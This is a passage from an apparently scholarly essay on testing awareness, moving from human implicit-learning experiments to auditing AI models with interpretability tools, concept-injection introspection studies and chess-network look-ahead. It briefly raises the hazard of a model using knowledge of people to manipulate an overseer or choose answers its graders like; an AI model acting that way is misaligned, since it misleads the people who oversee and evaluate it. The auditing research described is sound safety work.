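Ideally, an experimenter would ask people what they are aware of while they are learning, but the question draws their attention to what they are being asked about. Shanks and St. John cite an experiment by Baeyens and colleagues in which people tested afterwards appeared to be aware of 18% of the relationships between stimuli, compared with 77% if they had also answered questions about the relationships during learning. Most experimenters therefore test awareness later and infer what people were aware of earlier.

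Shanks and St. John set two conditions for a test of knowledge without awareness. The test must cover the information that actually improved people's performance (the *Information Criterion*), and it must be sensitive enough to detect the relevant conscious knowledge (the *Sensitivity Criterion*).

They apply both to an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues (1987), in which people pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. The trials came in groups of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7. Over thousands of trials, people became faster on trial 7, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. None came close to stating a rule or could even identify the four trials that mattered.

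However, Shanks and St. John point out that the position on trial 6 was informative by itself. If the target was in quarter A on trial 6, the probabilities for trial 7 were 1/3 each for A and D, and 1/6 each for B and C. Someone who expected A or D would be right two times in three, and could respond faster without knowing the full rule. Lewicki and colleagues counted people as aware only if they could report a complete sequence, so they would have counted a person who reported this simpler pattern as unaware.

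The experiment also does badly on sensitivity, because people showed their knowledge at the keyboard, with the same display and rhythm as in training, but had to describe it without those reminders. They might have had conscious knowledge that was strong enough to speed up their responses but too weak to come to mind when they tried to describe it.

The psychologists Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle stated the problem as two further conditions. An *exhaustive* test of awareness detects all the relevant conscious knowledge, and an *exclusive* test detects only conscious knowledge. The table shows how the failure of each of the four conditions can mislead an experimenter.

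| Condition | What the test must do | Error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Ask about the knowledge that people actually used | The experimenter asks about a rule, people used letter pairs, and their silence about the rule passes for unawareness |
| Sensitivity | Detect conscious knowledge at least as well as the performance test does | Weak conscious knowledge improves performance but not reports, so it looks unconscious |
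| Exhaustiveness | Detect all the relevant conscious knowledge | The experimenter counts whatever the test missed as unconscious |
| Exclusiveness | Detect only conscious knowledge | Unconscious knowledge raises the awareness score, so it looks conscious |

Sensitivity and exhaustiveness overlap, since a test that detects all conscious knowledge is sensitive enough. Because exhaustiveness is hard to demonstrate, Shanks and St. John suggest making the awareness test and the performance test as similar as possible except for their instructions. If the awareness test encourages people to retrieve everything they consciously know, they are unlikely to use more conscious knowledge in the performance test.

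Making an awareness test more sensitive may also make it less exclusive, meaning that it picks up unconscious knowledge as well as conscious knowledge. Recognition tests, for example, detect more knowledge than open questions do, but people can pass them by relying on a vague sense of familiarity. Perruchet and Pacteau's pair ratings have this weakness. A student might have given XV a 5 because unconscious knowledge made the pair feel familiar, so the rating doesn't show that the knowledge was conscious.

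Paul J. Reber (2013), a different psychologist from Arthur Reber, attributes much of the controversy to defining implicit memory by what is absent, such as awareness. Researchers then have to prove a negative. An auditor has the same problem when her probes find nothing.

### Asking people whether they are guessing

An experimenter can also ask people whether they think they know the answer, without asking what they know. This requires a distinction from Dienes and Scott's *Measuring unconscious knowledge* between two kinds of knowledge a person might be aware of. *Structural knowledge* is knowledge of how the training strings are built, such as "an M can start a string" or a memory of a particular string. *Judgment knowledge* is knowledge that a new string has the same structure.

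Native speakers often have conscious judgment knowledge without conscious structural knowledge. They can be certain that a sentence is wrong without knowing which rule it breaks. Dienes and Scott call this combination intuition. When both kinds of knowledge are unconscious, the person feels they are guessing.

Two tests, which Dienes and colleagues proposed in 1995, measure whether judgment knowledge is conscious:

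- The *guessing criterion* looks only at answers that people call pure guesses. If these are right more often than chance, people have knowledge that they don't believe they have.
- The *zero-correlation criterion* compares confidence with accuracy. If people are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, they don't know when they know.

In an invented example of these tests, a woman judges whether each of 400 strings is grammatical, and half of them are. She calls 100 of her answers guesses and gets 62 of those right. She is confident about the other 300 and gets 213 (71%) right.

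If she had really been guessing, she would have got about 50 of the 100 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Her result is therefore

z = (62 − 50) / 5 = 2.4

standard deviations above chance, and luck would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time. By the guessing criterion, she has some unconscious judgment knowledge. Her structural knowledge behind those answers must then be unconscious too, because Dienes and Scott presume that conscious structural knowledge would have made the judgments conscious.

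She was also right more often when she was confident (71%) than when she thought she was guessing (62%), which suggests that she had some conscious judgment knowledge as well. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the gap of 9 percentage points has a standard error of about 5.4 points, so z is only about 1.7. Her 213 correct answers are far above the 150 expected by chance, but they are evidence only that she knew something, not that she could tell when she knew it.

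Real subjects show a similar mixture of unconscious and conscious judgment knowledge. In Dienes and Scott's second experiment, 80 volunteers rated their confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. When they chose 50%, they were right 57% of the time, reliably above chance, so they had some unconscious judgment knowledge. They also had some conscious judgment knowledge, because their average confidence was slightly but reliably higher when they were right (69%) than when they were wrong (66%).

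### Are the guesses really guesses?

A sceptic could explain the invented result without unconscious knowledge. Suppose the woman had faint conscious hunches on 24 of her "guesses", all of them correct, but thought them too weak to mention. If she chose the other 76 at random, we would expect 24 + 38 = 62 correct answers.

Dienes and Scott report that Twyman and Dienes tested this explanation by telling people they were being underconfident. If people had been reporting some hunches as guesses, they should then have rated those answers higher, and their remaining guesses should have become less accurate. After the warning, people labeled fewer answers as guesses, but the accuracy of the remaining guesses did not change. They apparently couldn't tell which of their guesses deserved more confidence.

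The zero-correlation criterion can also wrongly classify conscious knowledge as unconscious. Suppose a man decides that grammatical strings end in M, applies this rule with equal confidence to every string, and is right 65% of the time. His confidence doesn't differ between right and wrong answers, although he is aware of the rule. Dienes and Perner therefore look for evidence that people know some strings better than others. When people classify the same strings repeatedly, they answer some consistently and others inconsistently, and they are usually right about the ones they answer consistently. If they still aren't more confident when they are more accurate, they are probably unaware that they know some strings better than others.

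The results also depend on how much practice people have had. Allwood and colleagues found the usual signs of unconscious knowledge in a short experiment. In a longer one with a different grammar, confidence followed accuracy closely, and people who said they were guessing performed at chance. This could mean that participants' judgment knowledge had become conscious while their structural knowledge remained unconscious, as in a native language. They might also have noticed that some answers came faster and inferred that they knew those answers.

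Dienes and Scott tried to measure awareness of structural knowledge more directly by asking people what each answer was based on. The main options were a guess, an intuition, a rule they could state, and a memory of the training strings. In their first experiment, 25 volunteers attributed 81% of their answers to guesses or intuition. These answers were right about 65% of the time, compared with 76% for answers attributed to rules or memory.

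The second experiment tested whether these labels reflect more than how people like to describe themselves. Half of the volunteers searched for rules during training and the other half memorised the strings. Half of each group also had to call out random numbers, to occupy their working memory. For answers attributed to guesses or intuition, accuracy stayed around 60% whatever people had done during training. For answers attributed to rules or memory, it was generally above 70% but fell to 60% among people who had searched for rules while calling out numbers. Calling out numbers seems to have interfered with deliberate rule-finding but not with the other kind of learning.

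This makes it harder to dismiss the labels as arbitrary, but the key effect only just reached statistical significance. The precedent is also discouraging, since Green and Shanks (1993) failed to replicate Hayes and Broadbent's (1988) finding that distraction affected conscious and unconscious learning in opposite ways. The labels also don't fully meet the Information Criterion, because someone who attributes an answer to intuition might immediately recognise XV as a familiar pair if an experimenter showed it to them.

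### Trying not to use what one has learned

In an *exclusion task*, people try to avoid using what they have learned. Someone who is aware of a pattern should be able to avoid it. If the pattern keeps appearing in their responses, they have knowledge they can't control, and their score can't be due to conscious knowledge alone.

In an experiment in Brussels, 24 students watched a dot move among four positions on a screen and pressed the matching key each time. The experimenters did not tell them that the dot followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions. Half of the students had a quarter-second pause before the dot appeared in its next position, and the others had no pause. When the experimenters switched to a different sequence, responses slowed by 100 milliseconds in the group with the pause and 68 milliseconds in the group without it, so both groups had learned something about the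 original sequence.

The experimenters then told the students that there had been a pattern and asked them to press keys in a similar sequence. Both groups reproduced parts of the pattern more often than expected by chance. Researchers using an ordinary awareness test would have stopped there and classified everyone's knowledge as conscious.

Next, the students had to produce a sequence that avoided the pattern. The experimenters counted runs of three presses from the training sequence and from an unpractised sequence. Students who had trained with the pause produced about equal numbers of each (30.4 and 31.8). Students who had trained without it produced more from the training sequence (37.7 and 31.6), despite the instruction to avoid it. They also couldn't tell familiar fragments of the sequence from new ones in a recognition test.

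This is more persuasive than a failure to describe the pattern, but each group had only twelve students. Three later sequence-learning experiments varied how much participants knew about the pattern and found no automatic influence on the sequences participants produced.

Dienes and Scott also argue that the task tests only judgment knowledge. English speakers can easily produce ungrammatical strings of words, although few could state the rules they are breaking. They think of a string, notice whether it sounds right, and reject it if it does. People might avoid a sequence of key presses in the same way, by rejecting whatever feels familiar.

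Fu, Dienes and Fu (2010), in *Can unconscious knowledge allow control*, found evidence that people could control their use of what they had learned about a sequence even when they said they had no structural knowledge of it. If people fail to avoid a pattern, this is evidence that their judgment knowledge is unconscious, but success doesn't show whether their structural knowledge is conscious.

### Small samples and noisy scores

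In many experiments, researchers conclude that people were unaware because their awareness scores did not differ significantly from chance. But a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. In *Underpowered Samples, False Negatives, and Unconscious Learning*, Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2016) examined this problem in research on *contextual cuing*. In these experiments, people search for a target among other shapes and become faster when a layout repeats, yet often seem unable to recognise the repeated layouts.

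A review covered 73 studies with 181 statistical tests of awareness. Most of the tests showed no significant awareness, but when the reviewers pooled the available results, the average score was 0.31 standard deviations above chance. With an effect of that size, an experiment on 16 people would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would require about 84 people.

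The pooled result shows that many of the original experiments were too small to support the claim that participants were unaware of what they had learned. It doesn't prove that all the learning was conscious. A recognition test may not measure only conscious knowledge, so unconscious familiarity could have raised the scores. A few aware people in each experiment could also have raised the average even if the rest were unaware.

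Shanks (2017), in *Regressive Research*, criticised another common practice, selecting people who score at chance on an awareness test and showing that they still perform well on the main task. Every awareness score includes some luck, so this selects people who were unlucky as well as people who were unaware. If the selected people took the test again, their average score would be closer to the group's mean.

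Suppose, for example, that the group's average awareness score is 60%, where chance is 50%, and that half of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people. The test's reliability is then r = 0.5, and the best estimate of someone's true score is

true score ≈ group mean + r × (observed score − group mean).

For someone who scored exactly 50%, this gives 60 + 0.5 × (50 − 60) = 55%. An experimenter who treats people with this score as unaware is therefore studying a group that has some awareness on average.

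Unreliable measures also weaken correlations. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.3, a perfect correlation between the things they measure would appear as a correlation of only √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3. A weak correlation between awareness and performance is therefore poor evidence that they are independent. Dienes, whose criteria many defenders of unconscious knowledge rely on, joined Vadillo, Shanks and two others to make this point in *Raising Awareness About Measurement Error in Research on Unconscious Mental Processes* (2022).

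The critique affects the two confidence criteria differently. The zero-correlation criterion depends on finding no relationship between confidence and accuracy, so a small or noisy experiment can produce a false sign of unconscious knowledge. The guessing criterion requires above-chance accuracy, which a small experiment is more likely to miss than to show falsely. But confidence ratings are noisy too, so people will have had a little confidence in some of the answers labelled as guesses.

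Dienes has recommended that, instead of "not significant", experimenters report a *Bayes factor*, a ratio that compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, one hypothesis would be that people had no awareness, and the other that they had enough to explain their performance. If the experiment was too small to decide between them, the ratio is close to 1, so the experimenter can't mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of unawareness. But a Bayes factor can't fix a test that measures the wrong knowledge. Whether people learn complex structure without any awareness of it is still an open question, and much of the older evidence is too weak to settle it.

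### Blindsight

People with damage to the part of the cortex that first receives visual information report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. But when an experimenter shows a square or a circle there and presses them to guess which it is, some are reliably right. This ability is called *blindsight*, and testing for it resembles applying the guessing criterion to sight.

The evidence from blindsight is open to a similar objection. The philosopher Ian Phillips (2021) argues that patients with blindsight have faint, abnormal conscious vision in the affected area, which they are reluctant to call seeing. A patient who says "I'm only guessing" might then be like the woman who had hunches too weak to mention.

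Patients can also learn about their ability from others. Dienes and Perner, in *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa*, consider a patient who concludes that he must be seeing something because the experimenter tells him he keeps getting the answers right. They argue that his seeing is still unconscious, because he knows about it only through an inference he is aware of making. The woman in the invented case could later learn that 62 of her 100 guesses were right, but this would not change what she was aware of when she made them.

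## Deciding whether awareness matters, and testing for knowledge of itself

A chess model can't give the verbal reports of awareness that people give in experiments. Before looking for a substitute for those reports, an auditor should decide whether awareness matters to her audit. The answer depends on what she means by "awareness".

### Three senses of awareness

*Felt experience*, or phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like to see red or be in pain. *Availability*, or access consciousness, means a system can use a piece of information for many purposes, including reasoning and report. *Second-order representation* means a system represents one of its own states, as in "I know this" or "I am guessing".

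In people the three usually occur together. A driver who notices a red light sees the colour, can brake or tell a passenger about it, and knows that she has seen it. In machines, one can more easily occur without the others. A laptop makes its battery level available to many programs, and the level is one of the laptop's own states, but few people think the laptop feels anything.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory behind the J-space experiments on Claude. In this theory, specialised brain processes share selected information through a "global workspace". In their part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, they hold that a person is conscious of something when it enters this workspace, and that nothing further needs explaining. They say a conscious machine would need global availability and self-monitoring, which correspond to the second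 and third senses above. They expect the puzzle of felt experience to disappear once scientists understand in detail how conscious processing works.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in the same collection, treat access and felt experience as separate concepts. They call the J-space results the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research on language models has found, but remain very uncertain whether such models feel anything.

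### Felt experience and the hazard of human knowledge

An auditor looking for knowledge of humans doesn't need to settle this dispute. Suppose two chess models have the same weights and run on identical processors, but only one of them, in a way nobody could detect, feels something when it registers that a player is a beginner. They would still pick the same moves in every position. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about what a system could do with information about people, such as tailoring its designs to win their approval or manipulating an overseer, and both models could do the same things with that information.

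The argument relies on the fact that a digital network's weights, input and any random draws determine every activation and output. This would be hard to establish for brains. A feeling can affect the output only through those activations, which the auditor can already record and change. Even if identical models can't differ in what they feel, the auditor still learns everything she needs about the hazard from the computation.

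Whether the model has felt experience matters a great deal to its welfare and to how people ought to treat it, but the auditor could not tell from the answer whether the model knows anything about people.

A better objection is that awareness seems to let us use information for more purposes, so information that a system is aware of seems more dangerous. A player who notices that her opponent is a beginner can choose a sharper opening, set a trap and refuse a draw. If she had registered the same thing without noticing, it might only have influenced her next move.

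I think the objection is right about the danger, but the extra purposes all come from availability, meaning that the information has reached more of the system's later processing. An auditor can test for that without asking about feelings. In the experiment with Spanish passages, changing the language in Claude's J-space altered its answers to questions but not the language it wrote in. If a chess network has one output for the next move and another for the likely result, the auditor could edit the activations so that a master registers as a beginner, then check whether one or both outputs change.

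Because of this objection, an auditor who finds that a model uses a fact should also report how many different things the model uses it for. Narrow use isn't necessarily safe, since a model that used its knowledge of people only to choose answers that its graders like could still do harm.

### How far Claude resembles a conscious workspace

Dehaene and Naccache suggested further tests of availability, adapted from experiments on people, including one on the effect of delay. Their theory holds that people can learn a link between a signal and the event it predicts without awareness when the two overlap, but need awareness when a gap of a second or two separates them. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river", with a varying number of other words between. In preliminary results, removing the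 J-space content impaired completion across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

Another experiment resembles the exclusion task. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told to name either that country or a different one. The experimenters removed the direction for the implied country from the early part of the workspace layers. Claude could still name France when asked to, but when told to avoid it, it failed about five times as often. Claude seems to have needed the early content to hold back the obvious answer, but not to give it.

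Dehaene and Naccache see several likenesses to the human workspace. The contents that Claude can report are also the ones it uses for flexible reasoning, many circuits read and write them, and most routine processing happens elsewhere. They also list differences:

- Human working memory holds three or four items, while the J-space can hold about 25 active concepts. Many of these overlap, and later analyses suggested about six coherent ideas.
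- In brains, information enters the workspace suddenly and all at once. The first draft of the J-space study did not show this. Later analyses found that ambiguous evidence turned into one definite interpretation in the later layers.
- Brain activity sustains itself through loops. A language model passes each input forward through its layers, although its own written text also feeds back into it.
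- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of a conversation, so they think it probably lacks any sense of a continuous self.

Dehaene and Naccache conclude that Claude approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, with differences that warrant caution. Their remarks on self-monitoring matter most for the audit. Before its training as an assistant, the model seemed to have a workspace but not self-monitoring. After that training, words such as "damn" appeared in the J-space when Claude failed to suppress a concept. They count this as something like error monitoring. It is weak evidence, because people write "damn" after all sorts of failures, including other people's, and the model could have learned the association from their writing.

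### Where awareness is what the audit looks for

In the other half of the audit, the auditor looks for knowledge that a model has of itself. A second-order representation is such knowledge, so here the auditor is looking for awareness in the third sense. A chess model that represented "I have probably misjudged this position" would know something about itself, whether or not it felt anything.

Tests for this are easiest to develop on language models, because an experimenter can ask them questions. The obvious first step is to repeat the experiments that psychologists ran on people.

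*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) tested two OpenAI models, gpt-4o and o3-mini, on three artificial-language tasks. In one, the models read paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. Some nouns took the plural ending *-ka*, and each of the others had its own ending. The models then supplied plurals for six new nouns and were then asked how they had decided and what patterns they had noticed. Each model did 15 runs in which five of the nine nouns took *-ka* and 15 in which three did.

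| Model and condition | New plurals ending in *-ka* | Runs that named *-ka* as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five regular nouns | 75.6% | 10 of 15 |
| o3-mini, three regular nouns | 56.7% | 7 of 15 |
| gpt-4o, five regular nouns | 41.7% | 0 of 15 |
| gpt-4o, three regular nouns | 5.0% | 0 of 15 |

The third row looks a little like Arthur Reber's result, since gpt-4o often used the regular ending but never identified it. But gpt-4o could have copied the ending it had seen most often without treating it as a rule. In the fourth row it hardly used the ending, so its failure to name a rule is not evidence for or against awareness.

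In another task, o3-mini rejected nearly every test sentence, and in many runs it said it had accepted only exact matches to the examples. This explanation fits the behaviour, but the model could see its earlier answers and could have worked out the explanation from them afterwards, as an outsider would. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

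The remaining task was close to Reber's. The models judged 120 letter strings, with feedback after each, and then answered seven questions, such as which letters usually come first and which letter tends to follow X. Both their judgements and their answers were better for the easier of two grammars. Ma and Xu call this a test of implicit knowledge. The questions suit the Information Criterion well, because they are about letters and pairs instead of the full grammar. But the strings were still in the model's context when it answered, so it could look the answers up, while a person would have had to remember them. The questionnaire can therefore show that a model can state these regularities when asked, but not that they guided its earlier judgements or that it registered using them. Asking for a confidence rating with every judgement would have come closer to testing this, because the experimenters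 could then have applied the guessing criterion.

### Putting a concept into the model and asking about it

When a model describes its own processing, an experimenter usually has no independent record to check the description against. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by creating the internal state himself. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its processing and that some trials would be controls. He then added a direction for some concept to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example in which the direction came from text in capital letters, and the model reported an overly intense, high-volume concept.

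The most capable Claude models detected and named about 20% of the injected concepts, with almost no false alarms. Even this low success rate can be good evidence, because a model that was guessing would sometimes have claimed an injection on control trials and would rarely have named the right concept.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, extended the method to models that also process images, and added a useful comparison. To inject a concept, they changed each chosen activation h to

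h + α‖h‖v,

where v is the concept's direction, with length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation. With α = 0.2, the addition is a fifth as long as the activation itself. The best of their six models, Gemma-3-27B, detected and named the concept in 34.7% of trials while looking at a blank grey image. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one.

An injected concept might simply make a model more likely to say the corresponding word. To test this, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues made the same injections but asked only for the first word that came to mind. The model gave the exact word in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. The injection alone therefore does not explain the higher rate.

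The ability was fragile, though. When the image showed an unrelated object, the rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Under a reworded prompt, the model reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures, although nothing had been injected, and offered associations such as "temptation" for an apple. None of the other five models showed a comparable ability to identify concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying what it is. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This is less than knowing what one is thinking. At best the model has the information "something unusual is happening", so an audit report should attribute only that information to it.

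### Privileged access and second-order computation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a test of introspection. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone (*privileged access*). The report must also come from a representation of the model's own task-related representations, such as "my answer was a guess" (*second-order computation*).

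Their example of a system that meets only the first condition is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect interventions very reliably without representing the activations as its own, or representing them at all. Both conditions matter because every computation in a network uses internal states, and most computations, such as judging whether a review is positive, have nothing to do with introspection.

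Comparing a model with another model can test for privileged access. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about grammar tracked their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. Singh and colleagues point out that even Binder's result does not establish the second condition, because a model could predict its behaviour by repeating the same computation.

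Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In one kind, the experimenter sorts texts into groups according to the model's activations, shows the model some examples with their group labels, and asks it to label new ones. Simple classifiers that received only the initial word representations, before any processing in the model, did as well as the models or better, so a model could succeed without reading its own activations. In one such task, Gemma-3-27B scored 48%, while a classifier given just two names from the text scored 57%. When Singh and colleagues grouped texts using activation directions unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always choosing the most common label. These experiments therefore do not show even privileged access.

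Lindsey's experiment was of the other kind. It meets the condition of privileged access by design, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unaltered and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

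Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original two-way test, but both often classified the gaslight trials as injections. When they could also choose "the text was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and add that even success on the three-way test would not have proved second-order computation.

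I think being unable to tell an odd prompt from an injection is a serious limit, but a state that registers unusual processing would still carry some information about the model. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, go further and count the detection of an internal change as introspective access if the report is grounded in that change, the route from the change to the report is internal, and the change doesn't translate directly into the answer. Whether a state meets such a standard depends on how the model produces its report, so the more recent studies examine the model's internals.

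### From an internal change to a report

Zou and colleagues gave models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". The text never changed, and they scored only the first token of the answer so that the model could not draw on anything it had already written. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of the injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The concepts were selected because earlier trials with them had gone well, so these figures overstate what the models could do with an average concept.

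They then searched for the attention heads responsible, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. A set of 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two later *router heads* influenced which one. In the most informative intervention, they combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model named the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%.

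This specific internal route from a change to a report about it makes the answers harder to dismiss as lucky guesses. It doesn't establish second-order representation, because a fairly simple alarm with a pointer could have the same two parts. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest when models answered in the assistant role that developers train into them. An auditor shouldn't assume that a model without such training has the same route.

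Probes can separate what a model registers from what it reports. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked a language model which one they had changed. They repeated this at several stages of the model's training:

| Stage of the 32-billion-parameter model | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
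|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was easy to decode long before the model could report it. Even when the network still had its initial random weights, a probe found the sentence in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. An injected change leaves traces in almost any network of this kind, so decoding it with a probe is no evidence of self-knowledge.

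Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a wider gap. He altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their reports scored about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Linear probes detected the interventions with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy in two of the models. A model fine-tuned to report such changes got all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials right, which shows that the test can detect accurate reports.

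One of Ferrara's models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence was noticeably lower after an intervention, with a score of 0.647. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would have missed this. Still, the confidence ratings may show only that the intervention disrupted the model's processing.

Ferrara concludes that current open models cannot introspect on this kind of change. That conclusion is too broad, since Zou's models were in the same size range and often succeeded. But Zou and colleagues chose the layer and injection strength that worked best, and kept only the concepts that the models located most accurately. Such choices can greatly affect the results, since Rubin's model was 89.6% accurate for changes at the first layer and 37.7% accurate for equally strong changes six layers later. A negative result therefore applies only to the kind of change and the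 place tested.

### Correct reports that bypass the state they describe

Suppose a neuron responds to the names of months, and a model learns to report how active that neuron is. The model could read the neuron's activity, or it could infer it from the text, reporting a high value when the word "March" appears. Both methods would be equally accurate until someone changed the neuron's activity directly.

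Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the second route *causal bypass* in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They fine-tuned language models to report single internal numbers, such as the activation of one neuron, and then tested the reports on natural values and on values they had substituted while the model was running. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports followed the natural values closely, but for many neurons in later layers they didn't follow the substituted values at all.

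Tang and colleagues accept a report as faithful only if it passes the tests on both natural and substituted values. A model that succeeds only on natural values is bypassing the state, while one that succeeds only on substituted values is probably detecting anomalies. When they included substituted values in the training, the models did much better on the intervention test and generally kept their accuracy on natural values. The skill carried over to new positions in a text but not to neurons or layers outside the training set, so it was far from a general ability to inspect oneself.

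An auditor who can't check a model's report about itself would benefit from knowing whether the report and the behaviour have the same internal cause. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, for example about the noise and price of washing machines. They never trained it to describe the preferences. At one stage, its choices followed the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions matched its choices poorly (0.25). Its descriptions became accurate only much later in training, when the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

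They then measured which internal components mattered for choosing and which for describing. In 32 pairs of models, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for models with accurate descriptions and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. This result is promising because the test doesn't require anyone to understand the description. However, all the accurate models started from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so some of the difference could come from the amount of training. The preferences also belonged to characters, so an auditor would have to show separately that the model represented those preferences as its own.

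### Testing a model that has no words

A chess model could have knowledge of itself without any language. The most plausible kinds are knowledge of its own errors, future moves and changes to its activations. Apparent knowledge of any of these also has an explanation that involves no self-knowledge, so the auditor needs a control for that explanation.

| Possible self-knowledge | Nonverbal sign | Explanation without self-knowledge | Control |
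|---|---|---|---|
| Its own errors | It declines positions it would get wrong | The positions look hard for any player | Another network predicts the errors from the board alone |
| Its own future moves | Its activations predict its later choices, including mistakes | It misjudges which moves are best | Someone else makes the later moves |
| Changes to its activations | It declines more often after an intervention | Anything unusual has the same effect | Strange positions, and random changes that harm its play equally |

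Passing, or *opting out*, can replace a verbal "I don't know". Suppose a correct move scores 1 point, a wrong move loses 1 point and passing scores 0.2. If the model's chance of being right is p, playing scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Playing is better than passing only if 2p − 1 > 0.2, so a model that tracked its own accuracy would pass whenever p was below 0.6.

Betting gives a finer measure. The auditor lets the model choose a stake b between 0 and 1, then awards it 1 − (1 − b)² points if the move is right and 1 − b² if it is wrong. The average score is highest when b equals p, the probability that the move is right. With p = 0.8, a stake of 0.8 earns 0.84 points on average, while a stake of 1 earns 0.80, so the model lowers its average score by exaggerating its confidence.

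Researchers have used similar tests to study whether animals monitor their own uncertainty. Singh and colleagues recount that critics reinterpreted the behaviour in first-order terms. An animal may avoid a difficult test because the stimulus is unpleasant or confusing, without representing its own uncertainty. Similarly, a chess model might decline to answer whenever the board is crowded. Singh and colleagues report that progress in the animal research eventually required evidence from both behaviour and the brain.

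The auditor can test this by training another network to predict the model's errors from the board. If the model's own bets predict its errors better, she has some evidence of privileged access. She could then disturb the model's activations on half the trials, leaving the boards unchanged. The observer network can't distinguish these trials because its only input is the board, so if the model's stakes fall when its play gets worse, they depend on its internal state. However, a simple mechanism that lowers the stake whenever activations are unusual could produce the same result. To check, she would have to trace the path from the disturbance to the stake, as Zou and colleagues did for reports.

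Most chess models have no output for passing or betting, and adding one can confound the test. If the auditor freezes the model and trains only the new output, she has built a probe, and the bets come from the probe rather than the model. If she trains the whole model, she may teach it the self-knowledge she was looking for, as Ferrara's fine-tuned model illustrates. A better test would use a decision the model already makes. Some chess programs decide how long to search before they move, so an auditor could check whether they search longer in positions they are about to misplay.

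### Is looking ahead a form of self-knowledge?

Future moves are the candidate with the most evidence. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The version in the study has about 109 million parameters and receives only the current position. It chooses a move in a single pass, without the step-by-step search that the full engine adds.

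Cruz built on a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues, which found that the network's choice of move depends on information about the move it would make after the opponent's reply. He used puzzles with one winning move and a known best continuation. To test what information the network used, he replaced its activations for one square with activations from a slightly altered position in which the winning move no longer worked. If the network then became less likely to choose the winning move, the original activations for that square had carried information the choice depended on.

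In many puzzles, the squares that mattered included the destinations of the third and fifth moves, counting both players' moves. The seventh move seemed to be near the limit of this effect. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but replacing the activations for the squares of those replies had little direct effect. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the activations for the squares needed for one line often led the network to choose the other. The results varied considerably between types of puzzle, but they are hard to explain if the network only matches patterns in the current position.

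The network would itself play the third, fifth and seventh moves, but it may represent "the rook takes on e8 next" without representing "I will take on e8". In Dienes and Perner's terms, it would then represent the move explicitly and the player implicitly. Similarly, a walker can work out the shortest route on a map without representing that she will be the one walking it.

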